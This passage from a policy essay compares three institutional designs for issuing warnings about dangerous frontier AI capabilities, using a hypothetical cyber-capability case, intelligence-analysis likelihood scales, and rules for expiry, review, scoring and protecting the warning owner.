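A hypothetical case can show what separation would change for frontier AI. The designs to compare, all versions of the arrangements described earlier, are a *separate warning institution*, a *protected warning officer* inside an assessment body, and a *single staff* that writes both kinds of document.

The head of the assessment body cannot block the protected warning officer's warnings or dismiss the officer for issuing one. The US National Intelligence Officer for Warning had a similar position but lacked this protection. With a single staff, the same head or committee approves both assessments and warnings, as at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

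The European Union comes close to giving both jobs to a single staff. Its scientific panel on AI advises on how to evaluate models and can also send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets any member start preparing an alert but requires a simple majority of the panel to send it. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission, so 31 must agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. If the panel first needs information from a lab, a third of its members must authorise the request, and the AI Office has another two weeks to process it. The AI Office's two steps could therefore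 take 28 days in total, not counting the votes or the lab's reply.

### One signal, three routes

Suppose an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that it takes over the kind of software that runs water treatment plants in 2 of 10 attempts. The lab plans to release the model on day 10. The evaluator doesn't know whether the attack would work at a real plant. Something like this could happen in the United States, where Executive Order 14409 establishes a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

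In a hypothetical case, whoever issues the warning can delay the release for 14 days, and three reviewers need seven days with the model to check the result.

| Step | Separate institution | Protected officer | Single staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's report arrives | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| A specialist in the software reads it | Day 3 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Who decides to warn, and when the hold begins | Owner, day 3 | Officer, day 1 | Editors, day 6 |
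| Reviewers get access to the model | Day 8 | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| Reviewers give their verdict | Day 15 | Day 10 | Day 13 |
| Hold expires | Day 17 | Day 15 | Day 20 |

The separate institution's staff are good at looking for danger, but none of them knows water-plant software, so the owner has to borrow a specialist from the assessment body. The reviewers also come from that body, and they spend five days agreeing terms of access with the lab. If they needed three more days, the hold would expire before they reached a verdict.

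The protected officer can consult a colleague on the first day. The head of the assessment body learns of the warning when the lab does, and may publish a disagreement but may not stop the warning. Because the body already has access to the model, the review is delayed only by the two days it takes to find reviewers who haven't advised the officer.

The single staff also understands the report on day 1. But in its latest annual assessment, it judged such attacks to be beyond current models, so the editors meet on day 4, ask for changes and approve the warning on day 6. If the lab had planned to release the model on day 5, the warning would have come too late. The editors' review causes this delay, not the shared office. If the staff let one named person issue the warning on day 1, that person would effectively be a protected officer.

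If the reviewers find that the attack works only on an old version of the software, which some plants still use, the owner narrows the warning, those plants update, and the hold ends. With a protected officer, the hold ends on the planned release date, so the lab loses no time. The single staff delays the release by three days and the separate institution by five.

The protected officer does best here because the assessment body has the right experts and already has access. But if a government were pressing that body to keep quiet, an officer who shared its budget would be easier to silence than a separate institution. A biological danger might also take longer to handle under all three designs. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former US defence official, argues for a government centre that would share threat information with AI companies. Hersman considers biology harder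 than cybersecurity because judging the risk depends on highly sensitive intelligence, and there is no established channel for sharing it.

Proposals for the United States differ on how many agencies to involve. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would strengthen CAISI as the government's primary institution for frontier AI safety, which could put both jobs in one agency. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, receive the reports while CAISI does the technical evaluation. Mehta acknowledges that neither agency has a mandate to require incident reports.

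### What the owner may do alone

The owner should be able to delay one release for 14 days, privately alert people at risk and require a review. Fining a lab, banning a model or switching off one that people already use should need someone else's agreement. As the earlier arithmetic showed, one person's judgement can justify a hold that does little harm long before it justifies a full response.

The US government had no such settled rules when it issued its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. Anthropic disputed the order, describing what prompted it as a narrow way around the model's safeguards. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which officials and the company invented the rules as they went, without a shared account of the facts. With a time limit and a stated standard of evidence, Anthropic would have known what it had to show and by when, though these would not have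 settled how dangerous the models were.

Some holds could be automatic. Under Mehta's plan, a test result that crosses a threshold declared in advance can trigger tighter controls at once. An automatic rule leaves little room for pressure, but labs may learn to stay just below a known threshold, and no rule can cover a danger that nobody anticipated. An owner would still need discretion over the other holds.

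The people who receive a warning also need to know beforehand what they will do with it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that there is no agreed escalation path for when a lab's safeguards fail, and recommends that labs, infrastructure operators and regulators share their plans with one another in advance. In a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a hypothetical lab names a chief safety officer as the regulator's single contact, so a warning owner would know whom to call, and lists the points at which the lab must notify the government.

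Davis would involve policy officials at every step, including the choice of topics, because leaders may believe a warning but be less committed to it than to a conclusion they reached themselves. Officials could likewise help an AI warning owner set thresholds. But if they voted on individual warnings, issuing one would again require agreement.

### Labelling a provisional warning

A provisional warning should describe what the evaluator saw and what nobody has checked yet. It should name an owner and give the probability and timing of the harm, the owner's confidence in that estimate, the evidence that would change it, and the date the warning expires.

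US intelligence agencies already have rules for much of this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203, gives analysts seven bands of likelihood, each with two permitted terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
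| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

*Likelihood* is the chance that the event will happen. *Confidence* is how much the analyst trusts the basis for that judgement, such as its sources. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. For the water-plant case, the owner might write: "It is very unlikely (about 10%) that attackers will use this model to disable a water plant within a year of release. We have low confidence in this estimate, which relies on ten attempts by one evaluator."

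The number in brackets matters more than the words. In the earlier worked example, a hold was worthwhile above about 6.6% and a full response above 40%. The first threshold falls within "very unlikely" and the second within "unlikely", so a reader who saw only the words could not tell whether to act. Many readers would also take "very unlikely" as a reason to do nothing. The scale stops at 1%, so it works poorly for catastrophes, where the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance can determine whether a precaution is worth taking.

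Confidence levels are less settled. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, agencies have struggled to apply the guidance because ICD 203 does not define the levels. An AI body could avoid this problem by listing the reasons for doubt, as in the example, instead of relying on "low" or "high".

ICD 203 also forbids analysts from shaping their judgements to support a policy. An owner can follow that rule when estimating the danger, but a hold is a policy decision, however small. Making that decision goes beyond what intelligence officers do, which is a good reason to give the lab a quick appeal.

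### Expiry, review and correction

The warning should expire with the hold after 14 days, unless the reviewers confirm it or the owner renews it once on new evidence. The expiry notice should make clear that the warning lapsed because time ran out, not because anyone found that the danger had passed. Without an expiry date, a weak warning can stay in force because nobody wants to be responsible for withdrawing it. Proctor also describes how people become fatigued after a long time on high alert.

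EU alerts have no expiry date, but the AI Office must close an alert if it decides not to act. Its two-week deadline starts only when the alert is complete, so the office can extend its own deadline by asking the panel for more information. An AI warning body should pause its deadline only when someone else causes the delay. If a lab refuses reviewers access to its model, for example, the days lost should not count towards the two weeks.

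Three reviewers should reach a verdict by majority vote within 12 days of the warning. None of them should work for the lab, report to the owner or have advised on the warning. They need to decide only whether the result is sound and whether the danger justifies going beyond a hold. The question of why the model has the capability can wait for the next consensus assessment. If the reviewers reject the warning, the owner has to lift the hold but may publish a dissent. If they confirm it, an official with the legal power to order a full response decides whether to do so.

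When new evidence changes a warning, its owner should send the correction to everyone who received the original and keep both versions available, with the reason for the change. The EU system must let the panel correct, modify or withdraw an alert, and ICD 203 asks analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from an old one. A government or funder that disagrees with a warning should be able to publish its objection next to it, but should not be able to have the warning removed, the way USAID had the Gaza famine alert removed.

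### Keeping score

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A warning that gives a 10% chance of harm scores 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, if nothing happens and 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, if the harm occurs.

For rare dangers, this score barely distinguishes a useful owner from a useless one. In the worked example, 20 of 1,000 signals were real. Someone who gave every signal a 2% chance would score 0.0196. An owner who flagged 16 of those 20 and gave accurate probabilities to both flagged and unflagged signals would score 0.0177, only about 10% better.

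The record should therefore also show hits, misses, false alarms, the lead time of each warning and the losses caused by each hold. Misses are visible only if the owner logs the signals they set aside, and someone else should check a sample of these. Outcomes that nobody can determine should have their own category.

Real warnings may take a decade to produce a useful record, but exercises could provide some evidence sooner. Mehta proposes simulated incidents, such as someone inside a lab stealing an AI agent, to measure how quickly people sort reports and respond. An auditor could also mix a few invented reports with the real ones, as long as they could not trigger a real hold.

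US agencies also grade the quality of analysts' reasoning against ICD 203. These grades can identify careless work before the outcome is known, but van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the rating scale is reliable or valid. Whichever measures an AI body uses, it should not dismiss an owner just for a run of false alarms.

### Protecting and checking the owner

A single owner can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

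Labs could influence the owner through access, flattery or the prospect of a job. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join a lab, disclosure of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check labs' claims. EU panel members cannot work for a model provider during their term and must publish their interests, but the regulation sets no waiting period afterwards. A long waiting period might discourage good candidates, because there are few experts and labs employ many of them.

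Mehta warns that government officials might also misuse the office, by using safety reports to monitor labs' capabilities for other purposes or by punishing a company that had fallen out of favour. The proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials use the data, court review and sunset clauses, under which the office closes unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause would stop a harmful office from lasting indefinitely, but it would also let a hostile legislature close a useful one by not renewing it.

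A fixed term offers some protection against dismissal. Members of the EU panel serve renewable two-year terms, so anyone hoping for reappointment has a reason not to annoy the Commission. A single five-year term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would be safer. But a government can still cut the owner's staff. US officials expected the 2025 cuts to ODNI to save more than $700 million a year, according to PBS.

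Removing one person can also silence others. An opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) argues that analysts who see their leaders sidelined for resisting pressure begin to censor themselves, which delays warnings. The OpenAI firings raised the same worry about lab staff. ICD 203 provides an independent ombuds whom analysts can approach in confidence, but they usually have to try their own agency's procedures first, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

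Overload is easier to fix. If an office receives 1,000 signals a year and each takes half a day to read, reading them all takes 500 working days, more than two people can do in a year. The owner needs staff to sort reports and a deputy with full authority to act at night or when the owner is away.

A second independent owner would catch some of the signals the first one misses, but would also place more unnecessary holds. If both have the error rates in the worked example and either can trigger a hold, together they flag 96% of real signals instead of 80%, and 19% of false ones instead of 10%. With a majority panel reviewing the holds, the net gain falls from about 522 to 413. The second owner would be worthwhile only if a prompt response avoided a loss of more than about 138, rather than the 100 assumed in the example.

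The second owner is more useful as protection against capture. Leaving salaries aside, a second owner is worth having even at the original figures if there is more than about a 17% chance that the first would stay silent about every danger. A cheaper version would have the second owner read only signals on which a staff member had recorded a dissent. This would let a junior analyst who disagreed with the first owner get another hearing without going to the press.

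| Rule | Nearest precedent | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner can delay a release | OpenAI's internal rule on pausing agents | Giving this power to one person outside the lab |
| Separate likelihood and confidence | ICD 203 | Using it for AI warnings |
| Expiry after 14 days | AI Office's two weeks to process an alert | Automatic expiry |
| Review by outside experts | Famine Review Committee | A binding 12-day deadline |
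| Versioned corrections | UN panel's promise to keep earlier versions | Sending corrections to every recipient |
| Public score for the owner | Evaluations of weather and famine forecasts | Logging rejected signals and adding test reports |
| Fixed term | EU panel's two years | A single longer term |
| Second owner | FEWS NET and the IPC | Two people with equal power to hold a release |
| Recorded dissent | National Intelligence Estimates | Sending dissents to the second owner |

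### The case against separation

The best argument for keeping the jobs together is that a separate warner gradually loses touch with the experts. Borrowing a specialist took only two days in the invented case, but a specialist who moved to the warning office permanently would stop doing research and might be out of date within a year or two. Good researchers may also not want a job in which most of their alarms are false. Short secondments would help, although the US Strategic Warning Staff had trouble getting agencies to lend it people.

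Two bodies can also give officials conflicting messages. A minister who receives a warning of a 10% danger from one office and a report calling the same danger very unlikely from another may not realise that they agree. Ikani's *Heed the warning* examines NATO's response to the fall of Kabul in 2021, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the Niger coup of 2023. The decisive failure in all three was that NATO could not turn its members' differing views into a consensus it could act on. Separate AI bodies could create a similar problem, though NATO's disagreements were between governments that had to act together, and a single warning office would not have removed them. Ikani recommends regular exercises in handling divergent views. AI bodies could hold these too, and could publish the warning and the reviewers' verdict on one page, using the same scale.

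The most serious risk of separating the two jobs is that the assessment body stops feeling responsible for raising urgent warnings. A scientist who notices something alarming while drafting an annual report may assume that the warning office already knows, or that raising it is somebody else's job. The warning office may never see the draft. Two bodies could therefore be slower to notice a danger than one.

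A rule could require assessors to pass any urgent signal to the owner within a day and to respond to every warning in their next report. But people can comply with it without taking it seriously. According to Proctor, analysts who must include warning language in routine reports often treat it as insurance against later blame. A protected officer who works alongside the assessors, reads their drafts and asks what worries them would probably hear more than a separate office that waits for them to submit a form.
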